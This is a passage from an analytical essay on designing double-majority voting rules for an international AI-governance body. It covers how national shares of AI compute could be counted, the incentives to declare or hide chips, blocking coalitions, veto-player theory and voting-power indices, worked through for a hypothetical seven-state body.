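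A country's share depends on whether the second majority counts chips or computing power. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage* reports, using Epoch AI's data, that China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower models. China would therefore prefer to count chips.

The second majority also depends on which kind of speed is counted. H100-equivalents are usually based on peak calculation speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of how many requests a chip can serve when it runs finished models as agents. That number depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50 per cent of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its capacity on this index, according to *Совокупная мощность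 ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the release. Countries whose companies buy the newest Nvidia systems would gain from the index. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, one leading chip delivered only about half the predicted output. Peak speed also misses things that matter for training, but it is simpler, and anyone can look it up on a chip's specification sheet.

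### Location, owner or user

Stargate UAE, a data centre complex under construction in Abu Dhabi, shows why assigning compute to a country is difficult. Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026) describes a planned one-gigawatt cluster that G42, an Emirati company, is building and that OpenAI and Oracle, both American, will operate. The cluster belongs to the United Arab Emirates if compute is assigned by location. If it is assigned by owner, the answer depends on contracts that outsiders can't see. If it is assigned by user, the cluster would be largely American, or would be split among the countries of OpenAI's customers. The choice matters even for this one site, because all the world's AI chips together needed an estimated total of only a little over ten gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100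 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), though that total is growing fast.

| Compute assigned by | United States | China | Everyone else | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, from trade records | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Chips supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 |
| Location, from known sites | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Large clusters that Epoch AI had identified by May 2025 |
| Owner's nationality | at least 71% | about 11% | 18% at most | Chips that companies had acquired by the end of 2025 |
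| User | no estimate found | no estimate found | no estimate found | |

The most recent figures, which Epoch AI released in October 2026, come from trade records. Epoch AI could track advanced AI chips through customs data because companies in Taiwan package nearly all of them (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). It added an estimate of the chips that China makes for itself. The figures show where chips went, but some of those chips may not have been installed.

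The figures from known sites are far from complete. Epoch AI compiled them by identifying individual clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds. According to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), even a more recent list of over 60 of the largest data centres, some of them unfinished, corresponded to only about 27 per cent of deployed compute. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the European Union under 5 per cent and all remaining countries 5 per cent. A body that switched from counting known sites to using trade records would nearly double the combined weight of about 190 countries.

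Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The American total must be higher, since it also includes smaller cloud companies and xAI. China's 11 per cent, which Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derived from the same database, is a share of electrical power, so it is only roughly comparable with these figures. Ownership can also be hard to establish. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

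Nobody seems to have published national shares of AI chips by user. The user's country arguably matters most for safety, because a Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia without importing any. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that it tracks ownership, not use, and that most developers of the leading models do not own their chips. Cloud companies hold the records of use, and they treat their customers' activity as confidential.

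All these figures are estimates based on company disclosures, customs forms and analysts' guesses, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only five large chip designers. China's share is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. If the rest of that total is right, China had between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 9 to 17 per cent of Stanford HAI's world figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and tries to narrow the range by counting chips in one article and estimating how much compute Chinese models would need in another.

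Customs records can also contradict each other. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A treaty would have to state whose record prevails.

Despite these problems, location is probably the best basis for voting weights, because inspectors can visit a building and the host government can cut off its power.

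### Companies with chips in several countries

Assigning compute by location also works for companies that own data centres in many countries, because each site counts for the state that hosts it. But the host state does not have full control over that compute. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide shows that a government can affect other countries through a company based on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain firms have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither a headquarters nor a factory establishes government control by itself.

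A treaty could credit part of each foreign-owned site's chips to the host state and part to the owner's home state. That would reflect their shared control, but it would bring back the disputes over ownership. If both states counted the whole site, the same chips would count twice toward the second majority.

It could also leave out multinational companies' holdings, on the ground that no government should cast votes on behalf of private property. That would remove at least the 71 per cent that the five American companies own, and what was left would be a poor measure of who could carry out a halt. Leaving these holdings in the total without assigning them to anyone would be worse, because they would count against every motion, as the emissions of absent countries did under the Kyoto Protocol. If a fifth of compute were unassigned, a motion that needed 60 per cent of the total would need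 75 per cent of the compute that members could vote.

Five companies own most of the chips, so if chips are counted by location, those companies' decisions about where to build data centers would move votes between governments. A government that wanted more weight could offer them land, cheap power and tax breaks.

### Votes reward declaring compute, and limits reward hiding it

If votes depend on declared compute, each member has a reason to declare as much as possible, including old chips that nobody uses and chips that have not been installed. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would equal 3.5 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total. A rule that counted only chips in operation would exclude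 them.

Building extra computing capacity to gain votes would cost more. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so one percentage point of Stanford HAI's total would have cost about $5 billion in chips. A Gulf state could afford that and would be left with useful data centres. But companies already build far more for profit, so the voting rule would add little to the race unless some member were a percentage point or two short of a veto.

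A limit on training has the opposite effect, because a member that means to evade it will want to keep some of its chips off the register. The two motives may not cancel out, although the *Federalist Papers* argued in 1788 that similar motives would do so in the American census, which determined both a state's seats in Congress and its share of direct taxes. A state that exaggerated its population would gain seats but owe more tax, so it would have reason to be accurate.

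Basing votes on declared compute wouldn't deter members from hiding AI clusters, because a cluster can be large enough to break the limit and still too small to affect the vote. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A thousand H100s, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that number in about a month. A member that hid them would lose about 0.006 percentage points of voting weight. The same member would have a motive to exaggerate its ordinary data centres to gain votes while keeping the small cluster secret.

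One remedy is to base the weights on records that members don't write themselves. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a body could count chips from sales and shipping records and give no weight to any without a documented origin. Smuggled chips would then add nothing to their holders' voting weight. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, with random audits. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), American policymakers are interested in technology that would help regulators check where a chip is. China could fairly object that its votes depended on American and Taiwanese companies' records. Inspectors would also have to count China's domestically made chips separately.

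Inspections to detect hidden chips would need to continue under any voting rule. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they propose having intelligence agencies look for existing chips and banning clusters of more than sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Keeping the inspectors separate from the officials who calculate voting weights would help, because a member could then admit a mistake to an inspector without risking its votes.

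### Updating the weights, and what a halt does to them

Weights based on compute go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI found that world capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips counted in a year-old table make up only about 30 per cent of today's stock, and those in a two-year-old table about 9 per cent. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that growth in new supply has since slowed to about 2.5 times a year, but a table would still age fast. The United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, then about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Weights fixed at the end of 2024 would now be about ten points too low for the United States.

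Updating the weights once a year seems about right, and the EU Council already revises its population figures annually. More frequent updates would give members more chances to time chip purchases or declarations around an expected vote. The body should also use weights from a date before anyone proposed the motion, so that nobody can add chips in response.

Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running approved models under monitoring during a halt, so a halt of that kind need not change members' shares directly. A halt that also banned new data centres would freeze those shares. The United States would then lose compared with the present trend, because its share of new chips is higher than its share of existing ones. Gulf states with data centres still under construction would lose too.

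If members had to shut down chips, annual updates to the weights would penalise those that complied. In the earlier example, A, B and C hold 60, 25 and 15 per cent of compute. If A switched off half of its chips and B and C kept theirs, A's share would fall to 43 per cent. B and C would then hold majorities of both states and compute, and could decide without A when to end the halt. A would foresee this and refuse the halt or delay its shutdown. The treaty could avoid the problem by fixing every member's weight at its level just before the declaration, as Kyoto fixed each country's share from its 1990 emissions.

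Fixed weights would become unfair if a halt lasted many years. Governments that joined later would have no weight, and a member that had since lost most of its chips would still vote as though it had them. The treaty could require the body to recalculate the weights after, say, three years, and could count chips that inspectors had verifiably shut down as if they were still running.

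## Finding who can block

Once a treaty fixes what each chamber counts, its quotas determine which groups of states can block a motion. Negotiators can list those groups before anyone signs, but they don't always do so. In September 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed changing the EU Council's thresholds from 55 per cent of states and 65 per cent of population to 60 per cent of each. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) notes that the working group had not examined the effects of its proposal. The change would have raised the number of states needed to pass a law from 15 to 17 of the 27, so 11 states could have blocked one instead of 13. Large countries would have found blocking harder, because a group blocking on population would have needed more than 40 per cent of the EU's population instead of more than 35.

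### Listing the coalitions

A hypothetical body has seven member states, A to G, which hold 60, 20, 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 per cent of the members' AI compute. A motion passes if at least four states vote for it and together they hold more than half of the compute.

The seven states can divide into yes and no in 128 ways. In the compute chamber, the 64 yes coalitions that include A win and the rest lose, because the other six states together hold only 40 per cent. If this were the only chamber, A would be a dictator. In the state chamber, the 64 coalitions of four or more states win. Only 42 coalitions win in both chambers, and each consists of A and at least three others, so A can still block any proposal alone but needs their support to pass one.

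A group can block a decision if its refusal leaves the rest of either chamber short of the threshold. In the compute chamber, A can do this alone. In the state chamber, any four of the seven members can, which makes 35 possible groups. Twenty of those groups include A, so they have more members than they need to block. The minimal blocking groups are therefore A alone and the fifteen groups of four drawn from the other six members.

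| Rule | Smallest winning coalitions | Smallest blocking coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of compute | A | A |
| More than half of compute, and four of seven states | A with any three others | A; any four others |
| Two-thirds of compute | A and B; A and C; A, D and E; A, F, G and either D or E | A; or B and C with two of D to G (but not just F and G) |

Under the double majority, the four smallest states can block a decision, though they together hold 12 per cent of the compute. Under a single two-thirds vote, any group that blocks without A must include both B and C and hold at least 34 per cent of the compute.

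B therefore has reason to dislike the double majority. It holds ten times as much compute as G, yet swapping the two would not alter either list. Raising the compute quota to two-thirds while keeping the state count would not help B, because A and any three others already hold at least 68 per cent of compute. A higher quota would help B only above that figure. At 75 per cent, for instance, B and C could block together.

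The lists also show that in 22 of the 64 ways to split the seven states into two opposing camps, neither camp can pass anything. In one of these splits, A, B and C, which hold 88 per cent of the compute, oppose the other four.

### Why a veto in one chamber is a veto over the whole

A motion under a double majority must win both counts to pass, so a group can block it if, and only if, it can block it in at least one chamber. The blocking coalitions for the whole rule are therefore all those that can block in the compute chamber, the state chamber or both.

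Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, give the general version. They define the dual of a voting rule as a second rule, whose winning coalitions are the first rule's blocking coalitions. When two chambers must both approve, a coalition wins in the dual of the combined rule if it wins in the dual of either chamber. *Dimension and codimension of simple games* (2016) states the same result for any number of weighted counts. (Valentiner and Volić reserve the term "blocking coalition" for a group that cannot also pass a motion by itself. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) uses it for any group whose refusal defeats a motion, which is the sense here.)

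Adding a chamber therefore never removes a coalition's ability to block, which is why A keeps its veto. A coalition also can't combine its strength across chambers to block. C, D and E together cannot block because they are one state short in the state chamber and 34 percentage points short in the compute chamber.

If a treaty instead lets a motion pass by either of two routes, a blocker must be able to block both.

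Members can also block a motion by staying away. George Tsebelis works through the arithmetic in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). If a rule requires half of all members and a third of them stay away, a motion needs three-quarters of those present. If half stay away, it needs all of them. In the seven-state body, two absences would mean that four of the remaining five had to agree. A treaty could count only the states present and voting, but then A would lose its veto if it stayed away. The compute count would cover only the other six, and B, with exactly half of their compute, would gain the veto.

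For a large body, the full list of smallest blocking coalitions is too long to read. *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (Kurz and Napel, 2015) counted 268,435,456 possible coalitions when the EU had 28 members, of which 30,340,718 could pass a law. About 7.2 million others would lose, but would win with any one extra member. The states outside each of these form a smallest blocking coalition, so there were also about 7.2 million of those. With 193 members, the number of possible coalitions has 59 digits, too many for any computer to list.

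Under a double majority, a group can block if it has enough states or enough compute, so two numbers are enough to check any group. With *n* members and a quota of *q* states, *n* − *q* + 1 states can block. If a motion needs at least *c* per cent of compute, members with more than 100 − *c* per cent can block. A negotiator can use these thresholds to test the groups that worry people, such as an existing alliance or trade bloc. Ehin (2025), in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, did this for a larger EU with an online calculator. The calculator identifies the coalitions that could adopt or block a decision, but Ehin stresses that it does not estimate how likely those countries are to vote together.

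### What the blockers want

Tsebelis's theory, set out in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as a way to compare countries with very different constitutions, covers that second matter. His veto players can be individual, such as a president with a veto, or collective, such as a legislative chamber that decides by majority, since the chamber must agree but no particular member has to. The seven-state body has one individual veto player, A, and one collective veto player, the state chamber.

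Suppose the only question is how long a halt on training should last, and each player prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal length. A would like four months. The state chamber decides by simple majority, so it follows its middle member, who would like twelve. The status quo is no halt. A would accept any halt shorter than eight months, because that is closer to four months than zero is. The state chamber would accept any halt shorter than 24 months. Both would therefore accept any halt shorter than eight months. Tsebelis calls the set of outcomes that can beat the status quo its winset.

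If a third player with a veto has an ideal of seven months, it would accept any halt under fourteen months, and the winset is still everything up to eight. If its ideal is one month, it would accept only halts of less than two months, and the winset shrinks to those.

Tsebelis proves that a new veto player whose preferences lie among those of the existing ones does not change what can pass, wherever the status quo is. He calls this absorption. If all the existing players prefer some option to the status quo, they are all on that option's side of the midpoint between the two, and so is anyone whose preferences lie among theirs. The number of chambers is therefore a poor guide to how often a body will get stuck. A panel of experts with a binding vote, for example, would make the body slower only when the panel's view fell outside the range that A and the states already covered.

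A halt whose length falls between A's ideal and the states' ideal cannot be changed. If a ten-month halt were already in force, A would agree only to shorten it and the states only to lengthen it. This locked range is wider when the veto players' ideals are further apart. Raising a chamber's quota also tends to widen it, because the chamber then needs the consent of members further from its middle.

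Real motions would combine the length of a halt with its scope, exemptions and inspections. When a chamber votes on several issues at once, it usually has no single middle member. Tsebelis substitutes an imaginary member near the chamber's centre and allows some slack for the different majorities that might form. This slack is one reason small changes can pass where large ones fail, and Tsebelis uses it to explain why President Clinton's health plan failed in Congress while more modest measures passed later.

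#### Who writes the motion

In the example, A and the states would both accept any halt of up to eight months, so whoever drafts the motion chooses the length. If the states draft it and A can only accept or refuse, they will propose just under eight months. If A drafts it, A will propose four, and the states will accept that as better than nothing.

If the player whose ideal is one month also has a veto, the states and A would each propose just under two months, so it would not matter which of them drafted the proposal. Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) makes the general point that the drafter matters less when fewer outcomes can replace the status quo.

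Some defenders of two-chamber legislatures would play down the drafter's role. The legal scholar Saul Levmore argued that requiring two chambers to agree tends to select an option that would beat every alternative in both, if one exists. Tsebelis replies that when a decision involves more than two separate issues, the chance that such an option exists is zero. A halt seems likely to involve at least three issues, so if Tsebelis is right, the vote narrows the options and the drafter chooses among those that remain.

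A chair or secretariat with the sole right to propose a declaration would hold a veto that does not appear in a list of coalitions. A treaty should therefore state who may put forward a motion, whether other members may amend it, and whether anyone can keep it off the agenda.

#### How well the theory does

Tsebelis's most striking example is Europe's Council of Ministers, where each government was a veto player until 1987 because decisions were unanimous in practice. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The timing fits his argument, but governments adopted the new rule because they already wanted a single market, and they might have passed many of those laws under unanimity.

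American evidence looked worse for Tsebelis at first. The political scientist David Mayhew counted important federal laws and found about as many when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party held both. If opposed veto players prevent change, divided government should have produced fewer. Tsebelis points to the Senate, where opponents can block a bill by prolonging debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. The minority party nearly always has more than 40 seats, so its agreement is needed whoever is president. This explanation is plausible, but Tsebelis fitted it to Mayhew's finding after it was published.

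Ganghof (2003) reviews this literature and separates studies that measure what the players want from those that assume it. Studies of an AI body can currently only assume it, because nobody knows how long a halt any government would accept, and governments may not know themselves until evaluators report something alarming. A designer can still use the theory to analyze absorption and drafting rights, which do not depend on exact preferences.

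### Deadlock as an objection and as a purpose

One objection to double majorities is that the body will fail to act when it needs to. The blocking lists support this objection, because a group that can block either count can block the decision, so a second required count can only add blockers. Four states with 12 per cent of the compute could stop the body from declaring that AI developers had crossed a trigger, even if every other member thought they had. Because AI develops quickly, the body may have little time to persuade the four states.

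A second chamber exists partly to block motions. Montesquieu thought that the two parts of a legislature protected liberty because each could veto the other. James Madison added that the less alike two chambers were, the less likely they were to combine for a bad purpose. A state chamber and a compute chamber differ about as much as two counts of the same governments can, so a motion that wins both is unlikely to let one camp exploit the other.

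Blocking power can also make commitments more credible. A government that orders its companies to stop training gives up an advantage, and it will be more willing to do so if its rivals cannot end the halt a month later by changing one vote. Similarly, Witold Henisz found higher growth and investment in countries whose political systems made it hard to change the economic rules. His data concern investors and taxes, and the parallel with AI developers is loose, but the mechanism seems to be the same.

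Tsebelis takes no side on whether a system should resist change, because the answer depends on whether one likes the status quo. He calls this point trivial and says he is surprised how often people ignore it. He also notes that "default outcome" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". The distinction has some importance for AI because a treaty can specify a default that differs from what companies are doing now.

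He argues that when a legislature cannot act, judges and officials become more independent and begin to make policy themselves, a problem that defenders of deadlock tend to miss. In an AI body, evaluators could end up deciding whether a halt begins by how they interpret an ambiguous test. Powerful members might also act alone, as the United States did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026. The case for deadlock is weaker where a refusal by the council leaves the decision to one government.

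The case for two chambers also does not justify giving a single state a veto. Montesquieu and Madison wanted one body to check another, but in the seven-state example state A alone can block the other six. A designer who accepts the case for two chambers may still want to change that.

### Clauses that weaken a lone veto

Existing treaties contain several devices for this purpose. Applied to the seven-state body, they have quite different effects.

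| Clause added to the double majority | To block, A also needs | Least compute that can pass a motion against A |
|---|---|---|
| None | nobody | no motion passes without A |
| A's weight capped at 40%, excess shared equally | B, or C, or any two of D to G | 36% |
| At least two states must object | any one state | 40% |
| At least three states must object | any two states | 20% |
| Compute quota falls to 25% after 60 days | B, or any three states | 28% |

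#### A cap on weight

With a 40 per cent cap, A gives up 20 points, which are split equally among the other six. B rises to 23.3 per cent, C to 11.3, D and E to 7.3, and F and G to 5.3. B, C and any three of the remaining four can now pass a motion over A's objection.

A cap prevents a single-member veto only if it leaves the other members enough weight to meet the quota. Intelsat's permanent agreement (United Nations 1981) shared the excess over its 40 per cent cap in this way. But a substantive decision of its board needed at least four governors with two-thirds of the total weight, so a governor at the cap could have blocked one alone had another clause not removed that veto.

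Under the cap, voting weights no longer match who has the chips. States with 36 per cent of the real compute could order a halt against the vote of a state with 60 per cent, and the order would have little effect if that state refused to comply. Equal sharing also benefits the smallest members most in proportion to their size. G's weight would rise from 2 to 5.3 per cent even if it bought no chips. A capped state gains no votes by declaring compute above the cap, and if companies build its next data centres in a friendly country, that country's weight grows instead.

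#### A minimum number of blockers

The EU's rule that at least four states must object to block a decision affects very few coalitions. Among the 28 members before Brexit, *Brexit* (2018) found only ten coalitions that won solely because of this rule, each made up of every state except three large ones, such as France, Britain and Italy. For the 27 members after Brexit, the paper gives 19 such coalitions.

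The clause has so little effect in the EU because no member comes close to blocking on population alone. Where one member has 60 per cent of the compute, the same clause decides whether that member has a veto, so the required number of blockers needs to be chosen carefully. If the seven-state body required two objectors, A could still block with G's help, which might be easy to get. If it required three, the five smallest states, with a fifth of the compute between them, could outvote A and B. If it copied the EU's figure of four, any four states could pass anything, and the compute chamber would have no effect.

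The clause also means that a large member one objector short of a block will offer aid or make threats to whichever small state is easiest to sway. American threats of tariffs and port taxes before the 2025 shipping vote suggest that this problem is real.

#### A second route through the states

In Kurz and Napel's formula for the EU rule, a law passes if it wins both the state count and the population count, or if all but three states support it. Requiring at least four states to block a law is therefore the same as letting all but three states pass it. Intelsat's board used the second form, so all but three governors could pass a substantive decision whatever their voting weight. The same number made a quorum, so a large member could not block a decision by staying away.

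The clause is easier to adjust when written as a route to adoption. A treaty could set the threshold as a percentage of states, so that the number required grows with the membership. In a body of 193 states, a dominant member would need three allies to block a decision under a four-blocker rule, but 28 if the route required approval from 85 per cent of states (165).

The drawback is that countries holding little of the world's compute could make a decision on their own. By location, the United States and China hold roughly 82 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022. If both objected, 165 other governments could still declare a halt with less than a fifth of that compute among them. Requiring a modest compute share on this route too, say a quarter, would prevent that, but it would also restore the United States' veto. All the other countries together, including China, hold only about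 28 per cent, so nearly every one of them with chips would have to agree.

#### A threshold that falls with time

The last device lets a veto expire. If the seven-state body required more than half of the compute at first but only a quarter after 60 days, B and any three others could act without A once the 60 days had passed. Intelsat's interim agreements used a falling threshold to reduce the middle-sized members' power to block. Drafters have to choose which quota falls, because lowering the compute quota takes power from A, while lowering the state quota takes it from the four small states.

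The members who gain from the lower quota have little reason to compromise while they wait for it. The delay also helps whoever prefers the default. If training continues in the meantime, a state that opposes a halt gets two more months of training. A shorter waiting period reduces this advantage but leaves less time to negotiate.

Under the EU's Ioannina compromise, as the European-history archive CVCE describes it, opponents who fall short of a blocking minority can have a vote postponed while the Council looks for a solution. Since April 2017 they have needed at least 55 per cent of the number of states, or of the population, required for a block. In the seven-state body, where four states can block on numbers, three could ask for more time. A treaty that removed A's veto could offer A a similar right in exchange, which might make the loss easier to accept.

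None of the clauses in the table affects the four smallest states, which together hold 12 per cent of compute and can still block any motion. The matching remedy would let a motion pass through the compute chamber alone if its supporters hold more than 85 per cent of compute, however few they are. A, B and C together would meet that threshold. The small states would then lose the protection that the state chamber was meant to give them, and they would probably ask what they had gained by joining.

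## Measuring blocking power against a single weighted vote

In the seven-state body, A has a veto whether a motion needs two-thirds of the compute or a double majority. The two rules have different blocking coalitions, but a negotiator cannot tell from a list of them how much harder it becomes to pass a motion, or how much influence each of the other six states gains or loses. Indices of voting power measure these differences.

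Counting votes is not enough to measure a member's power. Petróczy and Csató give the example of a committee whose three members have four, two and one votes. If a motion needs four votes, the largest member is a dictator. If it needs six, the two larger members must both agree. They therefore have equal power, although one has twice as many votes, and the smallest member has no power.

### Five indices and what they measure

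A body of *n* members has 2ⁿ possible patterns of yes and no votes, and the simplest indices treat every pattern as equally likely. A member is decisive if the motion would pass with its yes and fail with its no. Counting how often this happens means checking all 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns of the other members' votes, or 64 in the seven-state body.

Under the double majority, A is decisive whenever at least three of the other six vote yes. There are 20 ways to choose three of them, 15 to choose four, six to choose five and one to choose all six, so A is decisive in 42 of the 64 ways the others can vote, one for each winning coalition. B is decisive only when A and exactly two of the remaining five vote yes, which can happen in 10 ways. The same holds for each of C to G.

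In the formulas below, *w* is the number of winning coalitions and *d* is the number of ways the other members can vote that make a given member's vote decisive.

| Index | Formula | What it measures | A | Each other state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage probability | *w* / 2ⁿ | How often a motion passes | 42/128 = 33% for the whole body | |
| Banzhaf measure | *d* / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | How often the member's vote changes the result | 42/64 = 66% | 10/64 = 16% |
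| Preventive power | *d* / *w* | Share of winning coalitions the member could defeat by leaving | 42/42 = 100% | 10/42 = 24% |
| Initiating power | *d* / (2ⁿ − *w*) | Share of losing patterns the member could turn into wins by switching to yes | 42/86 = 49% | 10/86 = 12% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | Sum of *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*! | How often the member completes a winning coalition when members join in random order | 4/7 = 57% | 1/14 = 7% |

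Lionel Penrose devised the Banzhaf measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. James Coleman added passage probability and the indices of preventive and initiating power in 1971. *Voting Power* (2012) expresses the two indices as conditional probabilities. Preventive power is the chance that a member is decisive given that the motion passes, and initiating power is the chance that a member is decisive given that it fails.

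The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, instead measures the probability that a member turns a coalition from losing to winning when members join one at a time in random order. In the formula, *s* is the number of members who joined earlier, and the sum runs over every group of earlier members that loses without this member and wins with it. Under the double majority, A turns the coalition if it joins fourth or later, so its index is four-sevenths. The other six states share the remaining three-sevenths equally.

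Preventive power is the best measure for a study of blocking, because only a veto player scores 100 per cent. The Banzhaf measure mixes a member's ability to stop motions with its ability to get them passed. It gives A 84 per cent when a motion needs two-thirds of the compute and 66 per cent under the double majority, although A can block every motion under both rules. Many studies also rescale the Banzhaf figures to add up to 100, which would put A at 41 per cent and hide the veto. The Shapley–Shubik index divides a fixed total among the members, so it suits questions about how a coalition might share a prize.

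Preventive power can mislead without the passage probability. If the seven states had to be unanimous, each would have a preventive power of 100 per cent, but only one of the 128 voting patterns would pass.

In a body that takes a single vote by simple majority, preventive and initiating power are equal. They differ only when the quota exceeds 50 per cent, as *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) points out. A double majority separates them even when each chamber needs only a bare majority, because winning both votes is harder than winning either one. That is why A has 100 per cent of preventive power but only 49 per cent of initiating power.

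Specialists still disagree about how an index should treat members with a veto. Abizadeh (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, tests the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices against conditions that any reasonable index should meet for such members, and concludes that the results strengthen the case for a newer index, the Recursive Measure. Coleman's index is simpler for measuring only who can stop a motion, and anyone can check it by hand.

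### The seven-state body under six rules

The same counting works for other rules. Under a simple majority of compute, A is decisive in all 64 patterns of the others' votes. If a motion needs four of the seven states, each state, including A, is decisive only in the 20 patterns where exactly three of the other six vote yes.

If a motion requires two-thirds of the compute, A needs 6.7 more percentage points from the other states. Of the 64 possible sets of partners, 54 are enough. The ten that fall short are no partner; D, E, F or G alone; F with G; and either D or E with either F or G.

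Two of the rules in the table add a clause that weakens A's veto. In one, a motion with a majority of states but no compute majority passes unless at least three states withhold support. The 42 original winning coalitions still win, and so do seven without A, consisting of all six other states or any five of them. A is no longer decisive when it joins one of those seven, so its count falls from 42 to 35.

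The other clause caps A at 40 per cent of the compute votes and scales up everyone else's share in proportion. B then has 30 per cent, C has 12, D and E have 6 each, and F and G have 3 each. The original 42 coalitions still win. Without A, the other six states win only if at least four of them vote yes and the rest of the six together hold less than 10 per cent. The winning groups are all six states, any five that include both B and C, and five of the groups of four. A's vote is therefore decisive in 32 coalitions instead of 42.

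| Rule | Winning coalitions (of 128) | Passage probability | A's decisive votes (of 64) | A's preventive power | B's | G's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of compute | 64 | 50% | 64 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds of compute | 54 | 42% | 54 | 100% | 19% | 4% |
| Four of seven states | 64 | 50% | 20 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Double majority | 42 | 33% | 42 | 100% | 24% | 24% |
| Double majority, three objectors needed to use the compute veto | 49 | 38% | 35 | 71% | 31% | 31% |
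| Double majority, A capped at 40% | 52 | 41% | 32 | 62% | 38% | 23% |

Compared with a simple majority of compute, the double majority cuts the passage probability from 50 to 33 per cent and ends A's dictatorship. A votes yes in 64 of the patterns, and in 22 of them the motion now fails. Motions still cannot pass without A's vote, so the state chamber reduces A's power to pass motions but not its power to block them. The other six states, which had no influence under the simple majority of compute, each gain the same amount of influence.

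B is decisive in 10 of the 64 patterns under both the two-thirds quota and the double majority. Its preventive power rises from 19 per cent under the quota to 24 per cent under the double majority only because fewer motions pass. G's preventive power rises from 4 to 24 per cent. B therefore keeps its influence but loses its advantage over much smaller states.

Both clauses raise the passage probability and remove A's veto, but the objector clause helps the other six states equally, while the cap helps B and C most. Under the cap, B and C hold enough of the redistributed weight that a coalition without A can win only if it includes both. If the treaty instead split the excess equally among the six, as in the earlier version of the cap, there would be only 47 winning coalitions, and A's preventive power would be 79 per cent. The Shapley–Shubik index does not distinguish the two clauses in the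 table, since it gives A two-sevenths under both.

*Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) traces where each EU member's power comes from. It sorts the winning coalitions in which a member is decisive by whether that member's departure would leave them short on population, number of states or both. In the seven-state body, A's departure leaves 22 coalitions short only on compute and 20 short on both compute and number of states. Every other state is decisive only through the state count, so the compute chamber gives power to A alone.

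#### The same calculation for 193 states

Suppose a motion in a body of all 193 UN members needs the support of 97 states and more than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 is located in the United States. The motion would pass only if the United States and at least 96 of the other 192 governments supported it. If every government voted by coin toss, this would happen about 26 per cent of the time.

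The United States would have a preventive power of 100 per cent, and every other government about 5 per cent. China, with a tenth of the compute, would have the same formal power as a country with no chips. This would be true at any compute quota between 28 and 72 per cent, because the United States' vote alone would decide the compute count. China would have reason to ask for a quota above 72 per cent, or for a cap on the largest member's voting weight.

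### When one set of weights cannot do the same job

A single weighted vote can produce exactly the same outcomes as the seven-state double majority. If A has four votes, the others have one each, and a motion needs seven of the ten, then A and any three others can pass it, but the other six cannot pass it without A. The same works for the 193-state body if the United States has 97 votes, every other state has one, and a motion needs 193 of the 289. These weights no longer track compute, and American officials might object to their country's share falling to about a third.

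This works only because one member holds more than half of the compute, so that the compute chamber amounts to that member's vote. Capping A at 40 per cent breaks the equivalence, and an exchange of members between two winning coalitions proves it:

| | Coalition 1 | Coalition 2 |
|---|---|---|
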